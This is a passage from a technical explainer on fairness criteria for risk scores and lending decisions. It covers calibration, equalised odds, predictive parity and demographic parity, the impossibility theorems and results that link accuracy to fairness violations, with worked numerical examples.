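Equal accuracy guarantees neither equalised odds nor calibration. Suppose the lender makes 300 mistakes in each group. In group A, it approves all 1,000 good applicants and 300 bad ones, so its mistakes are all false positives. In group B, it approves 100 of the 400 good applicants and no bad ones, so its mistakes are all false negatives.

Accuracy is 85% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 30% in A and zero in B, while the false negative rate is zero in A and 75% in B. Approved applicants repay 77% of the time in A and every time in B. Rejected applicants would never have repaid in A, but would have repaid 16% of the time in B. No single pair of probabilities assigned to approval and rejection could therefore be calibrated for both groups.

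### Why a calibrated score can be more accurate for one group

The score with values 0.9 and 0.1 gives equal accuracy because everyone has the same chance of being misjudged. Most scores take many values, so this chance varies from person to person. If someone has a calibrated score of 0.9 and the lender approves them, the lender has a 10% chance of being wrong. At a score of 0.55, the chance is 45%. A group's error rate is the average of these chances across its members, so it depends on what share of them have scores near the middle.

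In an example from Garg and colleagues, an orange group and a blue group have 100 people each. After the lowest score is relabelled to match the repayment rate of the people who receive it, the possible scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75. The lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.5.

| Score | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, rejected | 40 people, 16 would repay | 40 people, 16 would repay |
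| 0.5, approved | 20 people, 10 repay | 40 people, 20 repay |
| 0.75, approved | 40 people, 30 repay | 20 people, 15 repay |

The score is calibrated in both groups, but the lender makes 36 mistakes in the orange group and 41 in the blue group, so its accuracy is 64% for orange applicants and 59% for blue ones. Garg and colleagues use the example to show that approvals also differ in reliability, because 67% of approved orange applicants repay, compared with 58% of approved blue applicants.

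Benger and Ligett point out that this problem remains even if the score is each person's true probability. They give a method for making approvals and rejections equally reliable, which may involve deciding some cases at random.

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) adds an example of a score that violates equalised odds even though it is perfectly calibrated in both groups and has the same AUROC in each. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so the score ranks people equally well in both groups.

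In the extreme case, the lender could ignore everything about applicants except their group, giving everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B a score of 0.2. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) uses such scores to show that calibration does not imply good prediction. The lender could also use the informative score for A and the group average for B. Calibration would hold in both groups, with 90% accuracy in A and 80% in B, but the lender would reject every good applicant in B.

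*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in accuracy between groups reveal more about the shapes of the groups' risk distributions than about the quality of the decisions. This is a good reason for auditors not to treat every gap as discrimination, but those shapes partly depend on what the lender chose to measure. If the lender has detailed records for group A and thin ones for group B, scores in B will cluster around the group average, and better data could spread them out.

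### Why ordinary training tends towards calibration

Most developers impose no fairness constraint. They choose the score that minimises the average loss on past cases, where the loss is a penalty for the distance between score and outcome. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this training produces scores that are close to calibrated within groups.

With squared loss, the penalty is (s − y)². Suppose people in group B with a score of 0.7 repay only 60% of the time. Changing their score to 0.6 would reduce their average loss by 0.1², or 0.01. Correcting miscalibration therefore always lowers the loss, and a model that can distinguish these people from others with the same score will tend to make the correction during training.

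Liu and colleagues compare a score with the best possible one, the true probability of a positive outcome given a person's features and group. The excess loss is how much worse the score does than this ideal. The calibration gap is the average distance between the score and the actual share of positive outcomes among people in the same group with the same score. For squared loss, they prove that

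calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

The excess loss is the average squared distance between the score and the true probability, so its square root is at least as large as the average distance. Averaging the differences over people with the same group and score can only reduce this distance, since positive and negative differences cancel. The square root of the excess loss therefore bounds the calibration gap, and the factor of 4 lets the same formula cover the weaker form of calibration.

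The calibration gap is at most 0.04 when the excess loss is 0.0001, but this bound rises to 0.4, which is almost no guarantee, when the excess loss is 0.01. The bound is also weaker for small groups, so an excess loss of 0.0001 allows a gap of about 0.06 for a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Liu and colleagues prove that the bound's dependence on the square root of the excess loss is unavoidable in the worst case.

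They give three conditions for the excess loss to be small:

- The model is flexible enough to represent the relevant patterns.
- It has enough training data.
- The available features roughly reveal each person's group.

The third condition matters when people who have the same features but belong to different groups repay at different rates. A model that cannot tell the groups apart has to give these people the same score, and more data will not change this. This may be why the substitute score that Coots and colleagues trained without race or gender underestimated defaults among Black borrowers.

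Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the Adult dataset, a common benchmark with records on 48,842 people, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Its scores were close to calibrated by gender and by race, and only slightly less so when the model could not use the group variable. More training data reduced the remaining differences in calibration between groups, but not the model's violation of equalised odds.

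The theory predicts this as well. Calibration and equalised odds conflict when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, and Liu and colleagues calculate a minimum size for the violation. They measure it as the average difference between a group's mean score and the overall mean score, among people with the same true outcome. For the best possible score, it is at least

(share of the variation in outcomes that remains unpredictable) × (average distance of group base rates from the overall base rate)

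Suppose no score could improve on the one with values 0.9 and 0.1. About 40% of the variation in repayment is then unpredictable, and each group's base rate differs from the overall rate of 0.35 by 0.15. The minimum is therefore about 0.059, which is also the actual value. Although this average is modest, the mean score among good applicants differs greatly between the groups, at 0.82 in group A and 0.55 in group B.

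Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate fairness standard only where one would expect ordinary training with enough data to be fair. If a developer reports that a score is calibrated, this may show little more than that the model fits the data well.

Later research extends the result to multicalibration, which means calibration on many overlapping groups at once. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for all but a few network sizes, the neural network of that size with the lowest squared loss is nearly calibrated on every sufficiently large group that a smaller network could identify. Training may not find that network. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that, on some benchmarks, ordinary calibration methods did better across groups than setting aside data for a separate multicalibration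 step.

Calibration can also be lost after training if base rates change. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports that when base rates change differently between groups, a score calibrated to the old rates becomes wrong by a different amount for each group. Suppose group B's base rate falls from 20% to 10%, while good and bad applicants each have the same chance of scoring 0.9 as before. The false positive and false negative rates stay at 1.6% and 43.75%, but only 80% of the people with a score of 0.9 now repay.

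## Proofs that some fairness criteria cannot hold together

The last example follows from an equation that links a group's base rate and error rates to the reliability of its positive predictions. Chouldechova used this equation to prove that predictive parity and equalised odds conflict. Several other researchers reached similar results at about the same time, during a dispute over whether COMPAS was biased.

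### Predictive parity and equalised odds

The equation uses the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive predictions that are right, or 1 − FDR. True positives make up a share p × (1 − FNR) of a group, and false positives make up a share (1 − p) × FPR. Dividing the second share by the first gives the number of wrong approvals for each right one, which is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Solving for FPR gives

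FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the number of good applicants for each bad one, which in the running example is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. The false positive rate is 10% in both groups (1 × 0.125 × 0.8 in group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 in group B). The lender satisfies equalised odds only because it makes one wrong approval for every two right ones in group B, compared with one for every eight in group A.

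If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the last two factors are equal but the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ unless both are zero. The lender could approve 320 good applicants and only 40 bad ones in group B. Its approvals would be right 88.9% of the time in both groups, and it would reject 20% of good applicants in both. But its false positive rate would be 10% in group A and 2.5% in group B.

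This lender satisfies both predictive parity and equality of opportunity, which Garg and colleagues show are compatible. But its false positive rates differ between groups, and the difference grows with the gap in base rates. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

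Chouldechova states the conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds without exceptions, and Garg and colleagues allow an exception only for perfect prediction. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that there are exactly two exceptions when base rates differ: a classifier with no false positives and a classifier with no true positives. The first is more realistic, since all of the second's positive predictions would be wrong. Suppose a cautious lender approves 400 of the 1,000 good applicants in group A, 160 of the 400 good applicants in group B, and no bad applicants. Every approval is right, and both groups have a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 60%. The lender therefore satisfies predictive parity and equalised odds with unequal base rates, although its predictions are far from perfect.

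### Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, study the scores behind the decisions. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with a positive outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people with a negative outcome have the same average score in each group.

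They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof needs only averages. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. The average score in the whole group is then p × y + (1 − p) × x. If the score is calibrated, this average must equal the base rate p, because among people with each score s, a share s repays. Rearranging gives

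x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

This resembles Chouldechova's identity, with x in place of the false positive rate and 1 − y in place of the false negative rate. The score with values 0.9 and 0.1 from the previous section satisfies it. Good applicants average 0.82 in group A and 0.55 in group B, so bad applicants must average 0.18 in group A and 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125 in group B.

If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. In the running example, x must then equal both 1 − y and 0.25 × (1 − y), which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every good applicant must score 1 and every bad applicant 0. The same argument works for any two unequal base rates.

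If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same equation and all three conditions can hold together. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three, though it is useless for choosing among applicants. But equal base rates do not guarantee balance. Suppose half of each group would repay, and the lender uses scores of 0.9 and 0.1 in group A but gives everyone in group B a score of 0.5. Both sets of scores are calibrated, yet applicants who would repay average 0.82 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

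Kleinberg and colleagues assume that whoever designs the score already knows how often people with each combination of features have a positive outcome, so collecting more records of the same kind cannot remove the conflict. The conflict also arises whether a person or a computer assigns the scores, and whether or not the features reveal group membership. Than (2026) argues in *No-Free-Fairness* that noisy outcomes, small samples and overly simple models can each make a classifier less accurate for one group, even when no two criteria conflict.

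The theorem still holds if calibration is replaced by a much weaker condition, that the difference between the groups' average scores equals the difference between their base rates. Matsui Smola and Smola credit this version to a 2024 paper by Rush Stewart and colleagues, and give their own proof. If x and y are the same in both groups, the difference in average scores is (p_A − p_B) × (y − x). This equals p_A − p_B only if y − x = 1, which again means perfect prediction. A lender whose scores are five points too high in both groups therefore faces the same conflict as one whose scores are calibrated.

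### How the two theorems differ

| | Chouldechova | Kleinberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Decisions | Scores |
| Reliability condition | Equal PPV | Calibration within groups |
| Error condition | Equal FPR and equal FNR | Equal average scores within each outcome class |
| Exceptions | Equal base rates, no false positives, or no true positives | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |

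Chouldechova's theorem has an extra exception because predictive parity concerns only positive predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a binary classifier can be treated as a score with two values, one for each prediction. Calibration then requires equal false omission rates as well as equal PPV. The cautious lender fails this stricter test because 37.5% of the people it rejects in group A would have repaid (600 of 1,600), compared with 13% in group B (240 of 1,840).

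In general, though, a condition that holds for scores may not hold for the decisions based on them. The orange and blue groups in the previous section had calibrated scores, but their approvals were not equally reliable. Groups with equal average scores can also have unequal error rates. If every good applicant in group A scores 0.7, while half of those in group B score 0.9 and half score 0.5, both groups' good applicants average 0.7. But a threshold of 0.6 would reject no good applicants in group A and half of those in group B.

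### Demographic parity and the other criteria

The previous section showed that when base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds only by predicting no better than chance. Matsui Smola and Smola prove the same for scores. The earlier formula for the gap in selection rates applies at every threshold, so for both criteria to hold, good and bad applicants must be equally likely to score above any given threshold. The two groups of applicants then have the same distribution of scores, so the score gives no information about who will repay.

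Some papers omit this exception. Kleinberg and colleagues say that demographic parity is inconsistent with their two balance conditions whenever base rates differ, but a score that gives everyone the same value satisfies all three. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* assumes in its version of the result that the score depends on group membership, which already rules out demographic parity. It needs to assume instead that the score depends on the outcome.

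Bargh and colleagues show the conflict geometrically. If a bank must select a share q of a group, then

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = q

where TPR is the true positive rate, or 1 − FNR. For each group, this is a straight line on a plot of TPR against FPR. Lines for groups with different base rates cross at only one point, where TPR and FPR both equal q. The bank can reach that point by choosing applicants at random.

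In one example, a bank screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom a third would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom a tenth would. If the true positive rate is 70% and the false positive rate is 30% in both groups, the bank selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. To select 30% of each group without changing the true positive rate, it needs a false positive rate of 10% for experienced workers and about 26% for young ones.

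Demographic parity also limits accuracy, even for a lender that knows exactly who would repay. A group's selection rate minus its base rate equals the fraction of its members who are false positives minus the fraction who are false negatives. The group's error rate is the sum of those two fractions, so it must be at least as large as the gap between the selection rate and the base rate. Demographic parity gives both groups the same selection rate, so their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* cites this bound from earlier work.

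Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates in the running example must add up to at least 30 percentage points. The lender could approve half of each group and make all of its mistakes in group B. It could also approve 700 people in each group, including as many good applicants as possible. It would then reject 300 good applicants in group A and approve 300 bad ones in group B. This satisfies both demographic parity and equal accuracy, at 85% in each group, but every mistake in group A denies a loan to someone who would repay.

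*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* also tests the conflict on real data by removing group information from a model's internal representation of each person. In one comparison on the Adult dataset, this cut the gap in selection rates from 40 points to 4 but raised the equalised-odds gap from 28 to 40. On the Dutch dataset, the gap in selection rates fell from 30 points to 1, while the equalised-odds gap rose from 5 to 31. The researchers also tried removing group differences only among people with the same outcome. On the Dutch data, this approach reduced the equalised-odds gap to 3 points but left a 27-point gap in selection rates. But on a dataset about crime in American communities, it raised the equalised-odds gap from 20 points to 28.

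When groups have different base rates, calibrated scores cannot satisfy demographic parity, even if prediction is perfect. The average calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so the groups cannot have the same distribution of scores. But Garg and colleagues point out that decisions based on calibrated scores can still satisfy demographic parity. In their example, 56% of the orange group and 51% of the blue group would repay, and a threshold of 0.49 approves 60% of each group. A threshold of 0.55 would approve 40% of one group and 20% of the other.

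Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together, but Garg and colleagues show that the true positive rates must then be inversely proportional to the base rates. In the running example, the lender could approve 400 good applicants in each group and nobody else. Every approval would be correct, but a good applicant's chance of getting a loan would be 100% in group B and 40% in group A.

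### A map of seven criteria

Defrance and De Bie looked for every combination of seven criteria that can hold together: demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, equal false omission rates, equal accuracy and treatment equality. They counted a combination as possible only if it left every entry in both groups' confusion tables free to vary, over a range of base rates. This excludes combinations that hold only when the groups' base rates are equal or some entry is zero.

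By this definition, all 21 pairs are possible, and so are these five sets of three:

| Criteria | Why they can hold together |
|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity, predictive parity, treatment equality | The first two imply the third |
| Equal FPR, equal FOR, treatment equality | The first two imply the third |
| Equality of opportunity, equal FPR, equal accuracy | The classifier has FPR = FNR |
| Predictive parity, equal FOR, equal accuracy | The classifier has FDR = FOR |
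| Demographic parity, equality of opportunity, equal FPR | The classifier has TPR = FPR |

No four of the criteria can hold together. If four could, any three of them could too, so all four sets of three drawn from them would be among the five in the table. No four criteria meet that condition.

Equal accuracy is compatible with each of the other six criteria and appears in two of the five sets. It can hold together with demographic parity, as it does for the lender that approves 700 people in each group, but no third criterion can hold with both. The same is true of equal accuracy and treatment equality, which together require that false positives make up the same share of each group and that false negatives do too.

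The last set in the table is only technically possible. TPR = FPR means good and bad applicants are equally likely to be approved, as in a lottery. Defrance and De Bie meant to exclude classifiers with too little freedom to be useful, but a lottery passes their test because the lender can choose any approval rate. Requiring the classifier to do better than chance would leave only four sets.

The definition also excludes some classifiers that are more useful than a lottery. The cautious lender that makes no false positives satisfies equality of opportunity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity. Defrance and De Bie count this set as impossible because it requires zero false positives. A perfect classifier satisfies five of the seven criteria. It fails demographic parity, and treatment equality is undefined because there are no mistakes to compare. Some classifiers can therefore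 satisfy sets that their map marks "impossible", which means only that a classifier whose predictions vary freely cannot.

### Why a finite checklist always leaves something out

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that, for any finite list of fairness criteria an auditor draws up, a lender can pass every one and still fail a criterion that the auditor did not think of. They represent each criterion as a test function, which assigns a number to each person based on their features. The number might be the person's income, or 1 if the lender approves them and 0 if not. The criterion holds when the function has the same average in both groups.

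Suppose everyone in one group earns $40,000, while half of the other group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000. Average income is the same in both groups, so a test based on income finds no difference. A test based on the square of income does find one, because the average squared income, measured in thousands of dollars, is 1,600 in the first group and 2,000 in the second.

Adding more tests does not solve the problem if income can take infinitely many values. Suppose the auditor has m tests and we divide the range of incomes into m + 2 bands. Moving people between bands without changing the size of the group or any of the m averages means satisfying m + 1 linear equations with m + 2 unknowns. These equations always have a solution other than moving nobody, and the altered group then passes all m tests but has a different income distribution from the original.

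The theorem applies to any two groups whose features have different distributions. The proof represents each distribution as a vector, usually with infinitely many coordinates, so that different distributions have different vectors. The difference between the two groups' vectors, δ, is therefore not zero. Each test function is also a vector, and the gap between its averages over the two groups is its dot product with δ. This gap is zero only if the test function is perpendicular to δ. A nonzero vector is not perpendicular to itself, so using δ as the test function always gives a gap.

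The same argument applies to equal error rates if we compare people with the same outcome, and to calibration if we consider features and outcomes together. Unlike the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues, it holds even when base rates are equal. Matsui Smola and Smola seem to go too far in describing their theorem as the source of these earlier results, because the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues identified follows from a few averages and does not depend on the length of the auditor's list.

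In practice, a short list of tests can capture most of the difference between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola counted how many of the most informative tests they needed to account for 90% of the squared distance between the groups' distributions. They needed 2 for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in the Adult dataset, and 30 for white and non-white people in Californian census data.

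A finite list of comparisons is also enough to show that groups have the same distribution when the data can take only finitely many values. If everyone earned $20,000, $40,000 or $60,000, equal averages for income and its square would guarantee that the groups had the same distribution of incomes. A yes-or-no decision has only two values, so one comparison of approval rates is enough to check demographic parity, and two comparisons are enough to check equalised odds. The theorem matters more for a lender that may change its threshold later. If scores can take infinitely many values, checking either criterion at a finite number of thresholds cannot guarantee that it holds at every other threshold.

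Matsui Smola and Smola are right that satisfying every criterion on a checklist "does not make an algorithm fair", but an algorithm can also fail their extra test without being unfair. The test function in the proof compares the applicants' features, not the lender's decisions, so the lender would fail whatever its lending rule, even if it approved everyone. In the income example, it fails only because incomes are more spread out in one group than in the other. That difference may matter if the lender turns away people with low incomes, but it is not a wrong in itself. Matsui Smola and Smola call such differences "residual unfairness", although they acknowledge in an appendix that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

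Removing a difference between groups can even do harm. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* gives the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. If a model represents sick patients the same way in both groups, it will not distinguish between patients with different degrees of illness, and a doctor who relies on it could miss how ill some of them are.

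## How close a predictor can come to meeting all the criteria

When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect score can be calibrated within each group and also give both groups the same average score within each outcome. This theorem does not establish how large the violations of these criteria must be, but Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation that links their size to the score's accuracy.

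### A total set by accuracy

The equation applies to any globally calibrated score, meaning that among all people with score s, a share s has the positive outcome. This is weaker than calibration within groups, because the score can be too low for one group and too high for the other if the errors cancel. For such a score,

weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = mean squared error × D

- Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' repayment rates among people with the same score.
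- Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome.
- The weight on each difference is the share of all applicants it covers, times the fraction of them in group A, times the fraction in group B. Differences therefore count most where there are many people and both groups are well represented.
- The mean squared error is the average of (y − s)².
- D is group A's share of the people who would repay, minus its share of the people who would default.

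All the differences are group A minus group B. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The earlier score with values 0.9 and 0.1 is calibrated in both groups, so its miscalibration is zero and the whole total consists of imbalance:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, group A | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Average score, group B | 0.55 | 0.1125 |
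| Difference | 0.27 | 0.0675 |
| Share of all applicants | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Fraction in A × fraction in B | 0.204 | 0.237 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0193 | 0.0104 |

The contributions add up to 0.0297. The other side of the equation is the mean squared error times D. The mean squared error is 0.09, since each prediction has a 90% chance of being off by 0.1 and a 10% chance of being off by 0.9. Group A makes up 71.4% of the people who would repay and 38.5% of those who would default, so D is 0.330, and 0.09 × 0.330 = 0.0297.

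The original lender, by contrast, satisfies equalised odds, with a 20% false negative rate and a 10% false positive rate in both groups. We can turn its decisions into a globally calibrated score by giving everyone it approves 0.812 and everyone it rejects 0.107, the overall repayment rates for those two sets of applicants. This score has zero imbalance, but its mean squared error is 0.115, so the total is 0.0380, all from miscalibration.

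### Why the equation holds

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we divide people into slices, the covariance between two quantities equals the average covariance within the slices plus the covariance between the slice averages. When one of the quantities is group membership (1 for A, 0 for B), the covariance within a slice is the difference between the groups' averages of the other quantity, times the fraction of the slice in A, times the fraction in B. The differences and weights in the equation come from this product.

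Slicing people by score gives

cov(outcome, group) = weighted miscalibration + cov(score, group)

This step needs global calibration, which makes the average outcome in each slice equal to the score. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, both covariances are 0.075.

Slicing by outcome splits the last term again:

cov(score, group) = weighted imbalance + remainder

The remainder, 0.0453 here, exists because the score tracks the outcome and the groups have different outcomes. It equals the variance of the score times D. The covariance between outcome and group equals the variance of the outcome times D. Subtracting one from the other leaves

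weighted miscalibration + weighted imbalance = (variance of outcome − variance of score) × D

For a globally calibrated score, the mean squared error is the difference between the two variances, which in the example is 0.2275 − 0.1375 = 0.09.

### What better prediction does and doesn't fix

D depends only on the applicants, so a lender can change the weighted total of the violations only by changing its mean squared error. Halving the error halves the total. If the lender reduces one violation without changing the error, the others must grow by the same weighted amount. The total is zero only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, so the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is a special case.

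Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no prediction. This is true of the total, but the total is a signed sum, so a harm to one group can cancel a harm to the other. The lender described earlier, with equal base rates of 50%, scores group A 0.9 or 0.1 and everyone in group B 0.5. If it had scored everyone 0.5 until it got better data on group A, the new data would have cut its mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.17 and left the total at zero, because the base rates are equal. But a 32-point gap would have opened between the average scores of the two groups' good applicants. Good applicants contribute +0.04 to the total, and bad applicants contribute −0.04.

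Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that positive and negative imbalances cancel, and they don't defend this as ethically acceptable. They suggest that a regulator could limit the largest imbalance or the sum of the imbalances' absolute values. Better prediction is not guaranteed to reduce either one.

They tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing dataset. They trained four kinds of model on each, starting with one feature and adding more. The total fell along with the mean squared error, close to the predicted line. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that estimates from ordinary samples, with scores sorted into 20 bins, are good enough to use.

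In their second, more informative experiment, Elzayn and Goldin ran nine existing fairness methods from two software libraries, including one that aims for equal accuracy. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another and to make predictions less accurate, which raised the total. They then trained models with a penalty on imbalance among positives alone, which corresponds to equality of opportunity. The imbalance among negatives also shrank on some datasets, but on COMPAS it changed sign.

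The tight link to accuracy holds only for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a lender predicts what share of a loan each person will repay, and shares are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The lender can tell only whether someone will repay more than half, so it predicts 75% or 25%. If group A makes up 90% of the people above the halfway point and 10% of those below, and group membership is otherwise unrelated to repayment, average repayment is 70% in A and 30% in B. The predictions are imperfect, yet they are calibrated in both groups, and people who repay the same share get the same prediction. This is possible because the lender never puts anyone in the wrong half. Elzayn and Goldin prove that the criteria conflict again when two conditions hold. Group A's share of the people at each repayment level must only rise or only fall as repayment increases, and average predictions must never differ by more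 than the outcomes do.

### Equalising one kind of error

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a lender whose scores are calibrated within groups can still equalise only one of the following across groups: the average score among good applicants, the average score among bad applicants, or a single weighted combination of the two kinds of error. Equalising two different combinations requires perfect prediction, and equalising them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction.

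One method makes the scores of the better-served group less informative. A lender using it picks a fraction α of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of repayment. The scores stay calibrated because people chosen at random repay at the base rate on average.

In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, group A's base rate is 0.5, so bringing its good applicants' average down to group B's takes

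α = (0.82 − 0.55)/(0.82 − 0.5) = 0.84

The lender has to discard 84% of group A's scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants' average score, A and B | 0.82, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Bad applicants' average score, A and B | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.45, 0.11 |
| Mean squared error | 0.09 | 0.1575 |
| Total in Elzayn and Goldin's identity | 0.0297 | 0.0519 |

The gap among good applicants is gone, but the gap among bad applicants is five times as large. Nobody in group B gets a better score. The lender had information about most of group A and chose not to use it.

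Equal average scores don't produce equal decisions either. If the lender approves only people who score above 0.86, it now approves 14% of the good applicants in group A and 56% of those in group B. It rejects about 759 good applicants in group A whom it would have approved before, and approves no one new in group B.

Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because all it does is make one group worse off, and because the lender picks at random whose information to withhold. But they prove that no calibrated alternative has lower average errors, assuming that the lender can't improve the scores of the worse-served group. Another calibrated rule could spread the loss more evenly within group A, but it couldn't reduce it.

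They tried the method on three datasets:

- On Adult, they equalised the average error among high earners for men and women. This widened the gap among low earners.
- On heart disease records for 906 adults, they counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. Middle-aged and older patients already had nearly the same weighted error, so the method changed little.
- On COMPAS, they tried to equalise the average risk score among Black and white defendants who did not reoffend, and found it impossible.

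The COMPAS attempt failed because a calibrated score can be no worse than the least informative one, which gives everyone the base rate. Matching the error for Black defendants would have required the score for white defendants to be worse than that. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that collecting better data on the group with the larger errors would be the most useful change.

### Allowing small differences

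Few auditors require rates to match exactly. Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another would repay, with 2,000 people in each. The lender approves 80% of good applicants in both, along with 176 bad applicants in the first group and 180 in the second:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 17.6% | 15% |
| Approvals that are right | 82% | 78% |
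| Accuracy | 81.2% | 83% |

With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, this lender satisfies equalised odds, predictive parity and equal accuracy all at once.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that such cases are common. They consider equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates and equal accuracy. If groups may differ on each measure by a tolerance t, and their base rates differ by g, then by their algebra a group's false positive and false negative rates can be up to 2t/g apart. With a 5-point tolerance and a 20-point base-rate gap, the limit is 50 points, and about three-quarters of all possible pairs of rates fall within it. With a 10-point gap, nearly all do.

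Replacing accuracy with predictive parity makes the algebra much harder, so Bell and colleagues divided each rate into 100 steps and counted the combinations that met the criteria. The count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a 5-point tolerance, they found solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were most common when base rates were near 50% and positive predictions were reliable.

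A fixed tolerance is too loose when rates are low. Bell and colleagues point out that false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% pass a test that allows a gap of 5 percentage points, even though one is 20 times the other. In their tests on real data, they required each group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times that of a reference group.

These tests covered 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups, drawn from five datasets. In each, a program looked for a list of people to select that met the limits on false positives, false negatives and predictive parity, with 70% of the selections correct. It found at least one such list in 29 of the 32. One of the three failures was predicting loan default in Taiwan with people grouped by education, where base rates ranged from 10.5% to 25.4%. Bell and colleagues expected finer groups to make such lists harder to find,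 because base rates tend to differ more between them, but the results were mixed. On five tasks from an American census survey, they compared racial groups with groups defined by both race and sex. For income, the range of workable list lengths narrowed from 5–50% of people to 5–35% with the finer groups. For travel time, it widened from 5–55% to 5–80%. It also widened for medical coverage and stayed the same for the other two tasks.

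Bell and colleagues show that acceptable lists exist, but not that a classifier could find them. Their program made its selections with access to everyone's true outcome, which a lender doesn't have when deciding whom to lend to.

A program can also meet the criteria too easily by selecting few patients. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the condition, and the program succeeded only when it selected 5% to 10% of patients. If it selects 10% of patients and 70% of those selected have diabetes, it finds only about 11% of the people with diabetes. The overall false negative rate is then about 89%, so the groups' rates can look similar even if the program finds cases several times as often in one group as in the other.

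The limits are much tighter for a calibrated score when base rates are far apart. In the running example, suppose a lender wants the average scores of good applicants to differ by no more than 5 points between groups, and the same for bad applicants. Elzayn and Goldin's identity then limits the score's mean squared error to 0.034. The score with values 0.9 and 0.1 has an error of 0.09, nearly three times that limit.

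Even when a score is only roughly calibrated, decisions based on it can be fairly similar in reliability across groups. Benger and Ligett prove that if no score is off by more than ε in either group, their method for making approvals and rejections equally reliable in both groups leaves a gap of at most 2ε between them. Scores that are off by up to 5 points could therefore produce a gap of up to 10 points, although the gaps in their experiments were considerably smaller.

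Matsui Smola and Smola prove a similar limit for a lender that wants to come close to both demographic parity and equalised odds. In each group,

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / gap in base rates

The left side measures how well the lender separates good applicants from bad ones. The original lender is exactly at the limit, since 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.21/0.3. To halve its 21-point gap in selection rates while keeping equalised odds, it would have to halve the left side. It could do this by rejecting a random half of the people it now approves.

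They also prove an approximate version of the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. If a calibrated score passes the m most informative tests for equalised odds, the average distance between score and outcome is at most 1/(√(m + 1) × base-rate gap). This guarantee is weak when m is small. Every calibrated score has an average distance of at most 0.5, and with a 30-point gap it takes 44 tests to bring the limit below that and more than 1,100 to bring it down to 0.1.

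### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

A lender can satisfy both calibration and equalised odds exactly if it requires calibration of its scores and equalised odds of its decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when this is possible.

The original lender can do it. It already has equal error rates, so it only needs scores that match its decisions:

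| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for approved applicants | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| Score for rejected applicants | 0.182 | 0.053 |

Each score is the actual repayment rate of the people who receive it, so the scores are calibrated in both groups. A single threshold of 0.5 reproduces every decision, so the error rates stay equal.

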